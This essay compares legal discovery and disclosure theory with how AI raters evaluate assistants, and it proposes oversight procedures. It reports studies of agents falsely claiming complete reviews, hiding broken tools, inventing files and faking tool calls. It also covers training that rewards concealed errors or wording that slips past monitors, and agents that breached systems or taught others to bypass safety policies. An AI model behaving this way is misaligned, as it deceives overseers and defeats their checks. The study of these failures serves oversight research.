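Finally, revealing something can still be harmful even when others know it exists. Smith notes that US securities rules make companies disclose the presence of certain technologies but not their details, and researchers have studied how companies then decide whether to patent them. Smith also cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, places or times, and attributed this to a wish to protect commercially sensitive information. Investors on a call can't compel an answer, but a judge who hears the same objection in a lawsuit can order production under a confidentiality order.

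Bad news from another source may also prompt a party to disclose what it had withheld. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) extended Dye's model to investors who learn bad news on their own. A manager who has been withholding moderately bad news may then release it, because it is now better than what investors fear. The release reveals that the manager had been withholding it. If an insurer's records suggested that one toaster in fifty catches fire, the toaster company might produce tests showing one in five hundred. The consumer should ask for the dates of those tests and the rest of the file.

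### Evidence nobody has imagined

In all these models, outsiders know what might be missing, even if they don't know whether it exists. A requesting party that has never thought of a kind of document can't suspect that its opponent is hiding one.

*Dynamic Awareness (2020)* considers a restaurant with a quality rating. Customers who know about the ratings can reason as Grossman's buyers do and conclude that a restaurant that doesn't show its rating must have a bad one. A customer who has never heard of ratings notices nothing missing, so the paper assumes that he keeps his original estimate of the restaurant. Any restaurant with a below-average rating can therefore stay silent without lowering his estimate. He also can't ask himself what a better restaurant would have done, because that requires knowing that it had something to show. The paper's assumption seems right for someone who has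 no idea that ratings exist, though a wary customer might have a general suspicion that he hasn't been told everything.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper gave the point a more general basis in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*. They analysed games in which players reason in rounds. In each round, a player discards any strategy that makes no sense, without ruling out anything the opponent might still sensibly do. This reasoning leads to full disclosure if everyone is aware of all the possibilities, but disclosure can fail if some players are unaware of one, however carefully they reason.

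In Dye's formula, as *q* falls towards zero, the dividing line rises towards 1/2, the average score, so every company with a below-average result conceals it. Restaurants do the same when customers don't know about ratings. In both cases, outsiders infer nothing from silence. But a consumer who thinks a fire test unlikely can still use one interrogatory to find out whether there was one. Being able to ask whether a named kind of record exists doesn't help a consumer who has never heard of fire tests, because she won't think to ask about them.

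An open question can work better because the responding party has to supply the categories. The requesting party can ask "What records does the company make when a product fails?" without knowing about QTrack or failure reports. It still has to think of an activity that leaves records, and the company can answer by listing only the obvious records.

Sometimes a third party has a reason to speak up. A restaurant with an excellent rating will want to display it, and a customer who sees it learns that ratings exist and may wonder about the restaurant next door. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness (2025)* lists work on related situations, including Francetich and Schipper's on when an agent benefits from making the other side aware of something before they agree terms. In a lawsuit, usually only one company has the relevant records, and there is no rival to reveal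 that such records are normal. But the defence in the New Jersey DNA case was lucky to have the audit of a similar program.

### Are people suspicious enough?

Unravelling also depends on people drawing the right conclusion from silence, and they often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver who could not otherwise see it had to act. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed about each other.

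Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, so information didn't fully unravel. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what senders held back. The receivers' actions largely matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failing to act on a correct judgement. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous.

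In a made-up version of such a game, a little credulity among receivers makes it worthwhile for some senders to withhold. Suppose that the sender's secret is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and that the sender earns more when the receiver guesses higher. If receivers interpret silence correctly, they guess 1 when the sender is silent, so every sender with a higher number does better to reveal it. If they guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better to stay silent. Those senders' numbers average 1.5, so the receivers' guess is too high by a full point on average.

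Later experimenters tried to make receivers more suspicious by letting some players consult others and, in another version, by basing the game on hygiene ratings instead of leaving it abstract. Information still did not unravel completely, and receivers' guesses about the hidden information were much the same in all the versions. Senders also contributed, since those with middling information would have earned more by revealing it more often, given how receivers behaved. Economists on VoxEU, a policy website, concluded that governments should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

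Players in a short laboratory game have little at stake, and a trial lawyer who has seen many productions is presumably harder to fool. Evidence from companies is mixed too. Smith reports research by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma showing that managers release bad forecasts more often than the standard models can explain, possibly because they want to be seen as candid or fear being sued. Silence may therefore be rarer outside the laboratory than the theory predicts, and less suspicious people may do better than they would against purely selfish senders.

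Still, lawyers lack the repeated feedback that helped receivers in the experiment. When a case settles, the requesting party seldom finds out what its opponent still held, so a lawyer could misread silence in the same way for decades without learning of the mistake. When the opponent swears that a record exists, the requesting party doesn't have to infer it from silence.

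## What does an AI rater not know about an assistant's evidence?

Someone who reads an AI model's answer can also be unaware of what was left out. An assistant here is a model that searches the web, opens pages, runs programs and tests, and then writes an answer. An AI rater is another model that scores the answer. Developers use these scores to compare assistants and to train them, and training makes an assistant more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A rater that reads only the answer is in the consumer's position, because only the assistant has seen the evidence.

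### What the rater may not see

Suppose a shop asks an assistant whether a certain toaster is safe to stock. The assistant opens twelve web pages, runs a script on the shop's returns data, and sends a second AI agent to read recall notices. It then recommends the toaster and cites four pages. The rater receives the shop's question and the recommendation, but perhaps not:

- the eight pages that the assistant read and didn't cite, one of which describes a kitchen fire
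- two runs of the script that crashed, and a third that skipped some of the rows
- a search for lawsuits against the manufacturer, which the assistant abandoned
- an earlier draft that advised against the toaster
- the second agent's report, which the assistant cut to one sentence

Trans-Pacific's requests to Hawaiian Airlines ranged from a contract it could name to notes it might never have thought of, and an AI rater's knowledge of an assistant's evidence varies in the same way. If the answer cites a recall notice, the rater knows that the notice exists but not what it says. The rater can guess that the assistant opened pages it didn't cite, but it doesn't know which ones. If it doesn't know that a second agent took part, it has no reason to wonder what that agent wrote.

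### How much the final answer leaves out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 recorded sessions in which real developers used coding agents, which are assistants that write and run programs. They compared each agent's final message with the software's log of its actions. On average, the final message referred to about one action in eleven.

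Most of this omission is probably harmless. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and few developers would want a list of 59 steps. But the reader can't tell which omissions matter. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained text searches of the test files and no test run. Reports were also less faithful when an agent had departed from its plan. The steps they implied then tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent did.

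Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a task with a clearer standard. They asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, for example in a security audit, and checked the logs to see which files the models had opened. A file counted if the model had read even one line of it. The models missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, 52.8 percent of the answers falsely claimed a full review, and another 27.5 percent did not mention the gap. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

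Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for runs that opened every file. When a model had read every line needed to spot a defect, its answer mentioned the defect 83 percent of the time. The other 17 percent is not a rate of concealment, because the model may not have recognised some of those defects. A rater that sees only the answer can't tell whether the model failed to recognise a defect or concealed it.

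Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus models. The rates they report are therefore a poor guide to ordinary work.

In a further 1,200 runs, the assistant was either required or forbidden to use other agents. Requiring them made reviews more complete, but when a review was still incomplete, the assistant didn't disclose this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

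A rater may also not learn that a tool failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models tasks that they could not complete honestly. When the tool for opening a file was broken, the models answered without mentioning the failure 62.5 percent of the time on average. When asked to download a file that didn't exist, they invented one 45 percent of the time. Results varied widely among these 2025 models. GPT-5 never passed off an invented file as real in the download test, but it answered without mentioning the broken tool in 62.5 percent of cases.

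Many of the tasks that Guo and colleagues set required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. They found that dropping that requirement reduced three models' rates of hidden failure by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. An assistant that may reply only "B" can't add that the file wouldn't open, so a rater that requires a fixed format may be causing some of the hidden failures. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems cut their rates from between 64 and 83 percent to between 25 and 50 percent.

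Some measured rates of faulty reporting are much lower. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) covers 739 trials in which an agent damaged a database. An automatic scorer found no usable account of the damage in 172 of them, but in 123 of those the agent had written no report at all, mostly because it ran out of turns. The researchers read the other 49 reports and found that 23 were accurate. That left 26 faulty reports out of 616, or 4.2 percent. The scorer's mistakes show that a rater can also wrongly accuse an honest assistant.

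Agents seem to do worse on longer analyses. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts audited agents' reports on multi-stage data analyses. Where the evidence did not justify continuing, the reports relied on invalid evidence an estimated 47 percent of the time. The experts examined only 40 such decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be from 31 to 61 percent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists 498 cases of omitted limitations for eight models on 100 research tasks. If each model attempted each task once, that is about 62 percent of the reports.

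These studies count unread files, broken tools and flawed steps. None directly counts how often an assistant leaves out a source it has read that contradicts its answer, such as the page about the kitchen fire.

### Answers with nothing behind them

An assistant can also claim more than it saw. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser on 220 tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent must see on screen to justify an answer. A judge model then used the saved screenshots to decide whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the agent had also seen the required facts, and whether the evidence also supported the answer's main claims. The table combines the results for both languages.

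| Model | Answer looked successful | Agent also saw the required evidence | Evidence also supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 83% | 70% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 50% | 35% |

A rater that reads just the answer sees only the first column. Even for Gemini, about two in five of the answers that looked successful lacked proper support. One agent, asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout, replied that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. The agent had reached only a page of search results with entries such as "Diabetes Burnout".

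The standard is deliberately strict and counts a correct answer from the model's memory as unsupported. That is reasonable for prices or opening hours, which change, but it means the last column understates how often the answers were right. The judge seems fairly reliable. It agreed with people on 91 percent of 126 runs. Three people also reviewed the 27 Gemini runs that it had marked as looking successful but lacking evidence, and all three agreed with it on 25.

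*EVIDENT* doesn't measure what an agent saw and left out. The shop's assistant could pass all three tests by reading the right pages and making only well-supported, favourable claims, without mentioning the fire.

### Training on what the rater sees

These habits may come partly from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well on that model. Earlier theory assumed that the people saw everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when they don't see everything.

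Call a full run *s* and its true value *G*(*s*). The evaluator sees only part of the run, *O*(*s*), and holds beliefs *B* about which full runs could lie behind it. The evaluator's estimate is the average value of those possible runs, weighted by belief:

*G*obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*), summed over all possible runs *s′*

Training then maximises the average of *G*obs instead of *G*, so it favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

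Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can install normally, in which case any error appears in the log, or add a command that discards error messages. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the installation works half the time, success is worth 10 points, failure is worth −5, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. Discarding the messages subtracts 1 point either way, because it makes later faults harder for the user to trace.

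1. A normal installation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, and the evaluator scores it correctly.
2. An installation with discarded messages is really worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 6 = 1.5 points.
3. If that installation works, the log looks normal and the evaluator awards 10. If it fails, the log is empty. An evaluator who thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried gives −3, halfway between −6 and 0.
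4. The average score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 points, so training favours hiding the errors.

Hiding errors scores better than reporting them until the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Training reinforces whichever behaviour scores better, so the assistant can learn to hide errors without intending to deceive.

Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when an evaluator overestimates an assistant's work by more than they would overestimate the best possible assistant's, and the work also looks better to them than that assistant's would.

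Suspicion can cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call "overjustification". Suppose that a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator assumes that silence means the assistant did nothing. Training may then favour printing a long log to prove that the work happened, even though the evaluator doesn't want to read it. Grossman's buyers could safely assume the worst about a silent seller, but a rater that does so may get the equivalent of a document dump. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and the truly best assistant isn't the one that looks best to the evaluator, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these faults.

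They then asked whether training could correct for what the evaluator can't see. In small simulations, training produced the right behaviour in three out of four cases when the developer knew exactly what the evaluator believed. But a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant discarded the messages, so no number of ratings based on the log can establish how much the evaluator would mind that.

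Later work tried several remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that in ordinary RLHF the reward model reads the whole run while the person sees only part of it, so the reward model can learn to reward hidden errors in runs the person approved. In the simplest case, the paper proposes training the reward model only on what the person saw. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a related failure, in which people wrongly predict how useful an answer will be to them, by looking at what happens after they act on it.

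The clearest experiment is in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Three small models had to answer questions by searching, but they also had access to a forbidden shortcut to the correct answers. Before training, the models used the shortcut less than 1 percent of the time. After training on the final answer alone, all three used it at least 99.7 percent of the time. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, they also presented the result as the product of an ordinary search.

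With a fixed monitor that penalised cheating, two of the models still used the shortcut almost every time and the third 37 percent of the time. Cheating fell at first, then rose sharply because training reinforced evasive wording that got past the monitor. When Li and colleagues also kept training the monitor, and had a separate model check its accusations against the record, use of the shortcut fell to zero. The paper describes deception as rising to nearly 100 percent on every task, but in its figures the largest model's rate on a role-playing task fell from 69 to 31 percent after training on outcomes.

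The models were small and the researchers had planted the shortcut, so this doesn't establish why commercial assistants overclaim. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

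Another explanation from Smyth and colleagues is that the training tasks were so easy that a model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Better raters would not fix that unless the tasks also became harder.

### Choosing which evidence to show

Even a rater that reasons perfectly can be at a disadvantage if the assistant controls the evidence. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender publicly commits to a rule for what to reveal and a receiver then decides what to do.

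Suppose that 100 of an assistant's 300 answers are right, and that the rater approves any answer at least 50 percent likely to be right. With no further information, the rater approves none, because each answer has a one-in-three chance of being right. The assistant then adds "checks passed" to all 100 right answers and to 100 of the wrong ones. Half of the 200 marked answers are right, so the rater approves all 200. The rater has judged the odds correctly, but it approves twice as many answers as are right. If the assistant marked one more wrong answer, fewer than half of the marked answers would be right, and the rater would approve none.

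Classic models reduce the evidence to a few categories like these. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the models to ordinary language. In one game, a language model plays a professor who has a full description of a student and writes a recommendation letter, and another plays the employer who reads it. A program tries different prompts for each side, finds the combination in which neither side gains by switching to another prompt already tried, and then searches for better prompts. The researchers report that this method reproduces the classic results in simple games and finds effective persuasion strategies in more complex ones, including courtroom scenes.

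This suggests that a fairly mechanical search can improve a model's choice of what to reveal, though it didn't test assistants under rating. The theory requires an assistant to announce its rule for what to reveal, but assistants don't do this. The researchers argue that two sides who deal with each other long enough learn each other's strategies, which has a similar effect. A rater could learn the assistant's rule if it later found out which answers were right. Otherwise, the rater is like lawyers who settle cases without learning what the other side held.

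### Where the comparison with a lawsuit holds

As in a lawsuit, the assistant has the evidence and the rater must work out what to ask for. The assistant's summary resembles a party's initial disclosure, since training may reward the assistant for showing what supports its answer. The assistant can also be wrong about its own evidence. If the second agent skipped half the recall notices, the assistant may pass on that agent's conclusion in good faith.

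The differences mostly favour the rater. The software can record every search, page and test as it happens, creating a complete log that the assistant didn't write. The consumer has no such log for the toaster company. The log removes much of the doubt about whether evidence exists, and the software could turn it into an index of the records' titles and types.

Whether a log can be trusted depends on the system that keeps it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and had tried ways of tampering with them.

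A rater can also question an assistant in ways that no lawyer can question Ruiz. A developer can save the assistant's state at the end of a task and put the same question to fifty copies, none of which has heard the others' answers. There is no seven-hour limit, and a clumsy question to one copy reveals nothing to the next. But copies of one model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty separate witnesses.

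An AI rater can also read a log at little cost, which weakens the burden objection that often decides discovery disputes. But it can still misread the log. Nam and colleagues found that their AI judge agreed with people 89 to 97 percent of the time when given a written list of the evidence on screen, but only 58 to 72 percent of the time when given the screenshots. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check agents' claims against the log, then checked 99 of the results by hand. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, while the person who read the same logs accepted 36 percent.

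A company that lies in an interrogatory answer risks a penalty, and the person who signed it may be risking their career. An assistant takes no oath, and the nearest equivalent to those risks is a low score, which deters lying only if the rater notices the lie. However, the developer can tell the assistant to volunteer bad news, which discovery law mostly doesn't require of a company. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction helps but isn't enough.

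The most serious difference from legal discovery is that a rater's scores can change the assistant. A company's lawyers may learn from one case how to word the next evasive answer, but a court's questions don't reshape the witness. In training, the rater's scores on many thousands of answers shape later ones. If the rater always asks about failed tests and never about abandoned searches, training may produce an assistant that discloses the tests but not the searches. Questions that worked well before this training could therefore stop working after it.

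## How could an AI rater learn what to demand?

Even if a developer lets an AI rater have any record it asks for, the rater has to choose which ones to request. A long task can leave more records than the rater has time or money to read, and it doesn't know what is in them. Like a careful lawyer, it could find out what records exist before asking for any of them.

The following procedure is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

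1. The software that runs the assistant gives the rater an index, which lists every record by title and type but leaves out the contents. The index takes the place of initial disclosure.
2. The rater sends the assistant written existence questions, as a lawyer would send interrogatories. The assistant answers with record numbers.
3. The rater gives a list of topics to a separate copy of the assistant, which can open every record and must prepare before it answers. The copy does the job of the designee in an organisational deposition.
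4. The rater questions each sub-agent, meaning any other AI agent that did part of the work, as a company's lawyer would interview its custodians.
5. The rater requests particular records by number, and the software supplies them unedited.

*Agentic4PDM* (2026), a design for diagnosing faults in industrial machines, uses a similar procedure. A judge model starts with several possible faults. It must declare which of 48 listed properties of the machine's signals it still needs to settle, and cite the evidence behind its request. The host software offers suitable tools, and the judge commits to some of them. Before running any, the software checks that the judge has chosen only tools on offer, has covered every property it declared, and isn't repeating an earlier measurement. Each result comes with the tool's stated limitations.

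That judge doesn't have to work out what kinds of evidence might exist, because the list of 48 properties specifies them in advance. A rater of general-purpose assistants has no such list, so it needs the first four steps to build one for each task.

### What an index is worth

Suppose the shop that asked about the toaster now wants a longer report. The software logs 118 records, and the assistant's report cites six of them. The other 112 are:

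- 61 web pages
- 22 lists of search results
- 18 runs of a script on the shop's returns data
- 7 messages between the assistant and a second agent, which read recall notices
- 4 drafts

The second agent opened one of the web pages, a fire service's bulletin about a kitchen fire. The bulletin calls the toaster "Brisa 2", the name the manufacturer uses for it abroad. The report doesn't mention the fire.

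The rater can read ten records. If it picks them at random from all 112, its chance of reading the bulletin is 10/112, or 9 percent. If it first uses the index to narrow the choice to nine pages from public bodies, three script runs that ended in an error, and two messages from the second agent, the bulletin is one of the 14 records left. Picking ten of those at random raises the chance to 10/14, or 71 percent.

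The second figure takes for granted that the bulletin made the shortlist. More generally:

*chance of reading a record = chance that it is on the shortlist × share of the shortlist that the rater reads*

If the titles were useless, a shortlist of 14 would include the bulletin 12.5 percent of the time (14/112), and the rater's chance would again be 9 percent. So an index helps if the shortlist includes the bulletin more than 12.5 percent of the time. If it does so half the time, the rater's chance is 36 percent.

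A rater with a fixed idea of what might be wrong can still do worse than choosing records at random. If it looks only for faulty calculations, it might spend all ten reads on script runs and never open the bulletin. It could guard against this by reading eight records from the shortlist and two at random from the other 98. Its chance of reading a shortlisted bulletin would fall from 71 to 57 percent, but across a hundred reports it would read 200 records that its shortlists had left out. It could use those records, as in an elusion test, to estimate how often the shortlists miss something important.

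The assistant can also make the bulletin harder to find by opening too many pages. If it opened ten times as many pages of the same kinds, the shortlist would grow from 14 to 140, and ten reads would find the bulletin 7 percent of the time. The developer could let the number of reads grow with the log, which takes more compute but removes the advantage of a document dump.

### Who should write the index?

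An assistant can describe a record usefully, for example as "fire service bulletin, kitchen fire, toaster sold as Brisa 2". Software might list the same page as "bulletin_0412.html, opened by agent 2". But the assistant may leave the page off its list, whereas the software will list any page it logged.

The table puts made-up numbers on this trade-off, for a shortlist of 14 and ten reads.

| Who writes the index | Bulletin is listed | If listed, it makes the shortlist | Rater reads it |
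|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| Software | 100% | 60% | 43% |

With these numbers, the assistant's index is better only if the assistant lists the bulletin more than about 63 percent of the time. Two findings give reason to doubt that it would. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites work by Shapira and colleagues, who found agents reporting that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted them. Most of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied also hid or failed to mention the unread files. Unread files are different from unwelcome ones, but an assistant that doesn't mention files it hasn't read may also leave out files that are unwelcome.

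Training could make an assistant's index worse if the rater gives higher scores to indexes that look good. The rater would then be rewarding the presentation of the evidence it was trying to check, and training would favour neat categories and reassuring descriptions.

It would be better if the software made the list and the assistant only described each entry. If the assistant describes 105 of the 112 records, the rater can read the other seven and still have three reads left. The assistant might instead misdescribe the bulletin as "local news, not relevant". To discourage that, the rater should compare the description with the contents whenever it opens a record, and deduct more for a false description than for bad news honestly described. It should give no credit for the index.

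Software can omit things too, since the program around a coding agent may insert text into a request to the model without saving it in its own history. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026), which studied whether coding agents used the notes that memory systems retrieved for them, therefore recorded the requests themselves. It analysed 8,000 runs, covering 500 programming tasks and four set-ups of three memory systems, and distinguished notes that the agent received whole from notes cut short. An index for a rater should likewise state whether the assistant opened a page or saw only a line of it in a list of search results, because an assistant that never read the bulletin can't have concealed what was in it.

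A list of events is also not enough to answer many questions about them. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log can support a yes-or-no finding that a regulator might need only if it gives each event a type that matches the legal category and records the relation on which the finding depends. Suppose one agent reads confidential papers about a company takeover and another sends a message to a trading desk. Each action is permitted on its own. A bare log can show that both happened, but not whether anything from the papers reached the traders.

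The rater has the same difficulty if it asks whether the assistant dropped something from the second agent's report. The log needs to connect the pages the agent read to its report, and the report to the sentence the assistant took from it. Software can record these connections as they arise, but not that a page contradicts the recommendation, because somebody has to read both to judge that. Janssen claims only that types and relations are necessary, and accepts that a record may have both and still be incomplete or false. He has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would work from a bare log, a log with relations, or a log with relations and types, but he reports no results yet.

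### Asking what exists

The index gives the rater titles. To learn more before it uses a read, it can ask, "Does any record report a fire in this model?" The assistant might reply that no record reports a fire in the model the shop named. That would be literally true, because the bulletin uses the name "Brisa 2".

A lawyer would have to serve another interrogatory, but a developer can tell the assistant to answer the purpose of a question and to list the closest records it excluded, with reasons. The rater should also start with broad questions, such as one about fire, smoke or burning in any product by this manufacturer under any name.

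Software could check the answer "none" too. In Xu and colleagues' study, an AI judge used one tool to search the recorded run and another to read parts of it, then decided whether each note had influenced the agent. To conclude that a note had no influence, the judge had to read in full every step where the note could have had one, and search excerpts didn't count. A program rejected any answer that broke these rules and returned a list of the violations. If the judge still hadn't finished reading, it had to record the point as undetermined. Under the same rule, the assistant could answer "none" about fires only if the log showed that it had opened all the records in question.

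Questions also reveal what the rater suspects. This does limited harm within a single rating if the software closes the log before the first question, because the assistant can then prepare an excuse but can't remove the bulletin. Training is a greater risk because it may teach the assistant to disclose only what the rater usually asks about. The rater can make this harder to learn by varying its questions between tasks and including some it has no particular reason to ask.

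An assistant could also learn not to look for adverse records. If it never opens the bulletin, no index will list the bulletin and no question about records will uncover it. The rater could give the shop's question to another model, let that model run a few searches, and compare the results with the index. But if the rater marks down every report for which it finds an adverse record, it punishes the assistant for searching well. A report that mentions the Brisa 2 fire and explains why the toaster is still safe should lose no marks.

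### Can models ask good questions?

All this depends on the rater thinking of the right questions, and a weak one may not. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested models on puzzles that withheld most of the necessary facts, giving them 25 rounds of questions to find out the rest. In one puzzle, the model interrogated five murder suspects, some of whom were there to mislead it. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions to explain a strange event. In the third, it guessed a four-digit number, and after each guess learned how many digits were in the right place and how many were correct but in the wrong place.

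GPT-4o found the number 35 percent of the time, although a methodical player can always find it within seven guesses. Models often asked vague or repetitive questions. Their progress towards a solution rose by 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5 points between rounds 20 and 25. Detailed instructions and extra training on successful questions helped little, though larger models performed better.

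A model also has to notice that something is missing. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, removed the goal or one of the premises from mathematical problems, making them impossible to solve. Given only the problem, five models asked for the missing information about a quarter of the time. When the instructions told them to ask if they needed to, the rate rose to about half. The instruction caused few unnecessary questions. No model asked for more information on more than 8.3 percent of the complete problems. So a developer should tell a rater that it may be missing information and should ask for it.

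The models in both studies are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But the number puzzle has only 5,040 possible answers, while a rater doesn't know what the possibilities are.

People can help a weak rater by writing some of its questions in advance. For almost any task, it is useful to ask which steps failed, which searches the assistant gave up on, and which records someone who disagreed with the answer would cite. Standard questions are the easiest for an assistant to learn to anticipate in training, though, so they should supplement questions written for the task.

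### Questioning a copy

The copy in step 3 should have a different incentive from the assistant that wrote the report. The developer can score the copy only on whether its answers match the records, not on how well the report does. For the shop's report, the rater might list three topics: every name the records use for the toaster, everything in them that counts against stocking it, and every step that failed. By preparing for the first topic, the copy could find "Brisa 2", a name the rater could not have guessed.

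Since a copy of the assistant may share its mistakes, a model from another developer could replace the copy, but that model would have to learn the task from the log.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the only witness has an interest in the outcome. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about short stories they couldn't read. In "consultancy", the judge questioned one person who had read the story and had a 50 percent chance of being assigned to argue for the wrong answer. In debate, two people who had read it argued for opposing answers, and the judge could question both. In both formats, the readers could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations.

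Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, one cause was that the judge failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than debaters did, but they could choose which passages to quote, and the judge didn't know what else to ask for.

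When AI models took the place of the readers, judges did about equally well with debate (78 percent) and consultancy (80 percent). The 2023 models were poor at arguing for a wrong answer, so this result may not hold for better models.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the experiment with stronger AI debaters:

| Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
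|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

As consultants became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate. In debate the effect went the other way.

In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges who could question the debaters after each round did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. This casts doubt on a procedure that consists largely of questions. The judges' questions probably added little because the opponent already had a strong incentive to produce the damaging passage. In consultancy there is no opponent to produce it, and the most common mistake was again the judge's failure to draw out key quotations. Questions probably matter most when nobody who has read the evidence is arguing the other side.

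Debate has also done better than consultancy outside made-up stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy.

The developer should therefore add an opponent to step 3 by telling a second copy with full access to find whatever in the records most damages the report. A company doesn't have to lend the other side an employee who has read all its files, but a developer can do something close to that. The opponent addresses the knowledge problem better than anything else in the procedure, because it can look for damaging records without the rater having to ask the right question.

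However, an opponent may win by arguing well rather than being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, produced 68 written debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement: extra length, jargon, a fallacy, or repeated emphasis on an early claim. Each of 369 people judged one debate without access to the original story. The tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

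The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates would probably show a smaller shift. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect by itself. Still, the finding is a good reason to limit what the opponent can submit. The opponent could submit only record numbers and short quotations, and the rater could ask the software for the records themselves. Khan and colleagues also think useful debates need evidence the judge can verify, because otherwise a debater could invent a different story.

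Experiments can test whether a rater needs more than the opponent's first list. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a suitable comparison between judges who see the whole exchange and judges who see only the initial answer and the critic's opening.

### Asking each sub-agent

The assistant that wrote the shop's report may never have seen the bulletin. The second agent opened the bulletin but left it out of the summary it sent back. Janssen warns that summarising can break the link between a source and a conclusion, so the log may not show the loss.

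The rater can ask the second agent what the assistant told it to find, what it read, and what it left out of its summary. The answers might reveal an honest mistake, for example that the agent read a bulletin about a "Brisa 2" but left it out because it couldn't match the name to the shop's toaster.

The rater can question a sub-agent that has finished only if the software saved its state. If there are hundreds of sub-agents, the software can calculate which ones read the most and reported the least, and the rater could start with those. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recounts that Shapira and colleagues saw one compromised agent teach others to bypass safety policies, so the rater should question sub-agents separately.

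### Reading the records and using them

The rater can now request the bulletin and the second agent's summary, using two of its ten reads. It can use the other eight on the failed script runs and on records drawn at random. The rater should use the copy's answers and the sub-agents' explanations only to find records. Nam and colleagues set a similar rule for their judge of browser agents. The judge first lists what is visible in the screenshots. While doing so, it may not look at the agent's answer or decide whether the agent succeeded, and it may not count the agent's thoughts as evidence unless the same information is on the screen.

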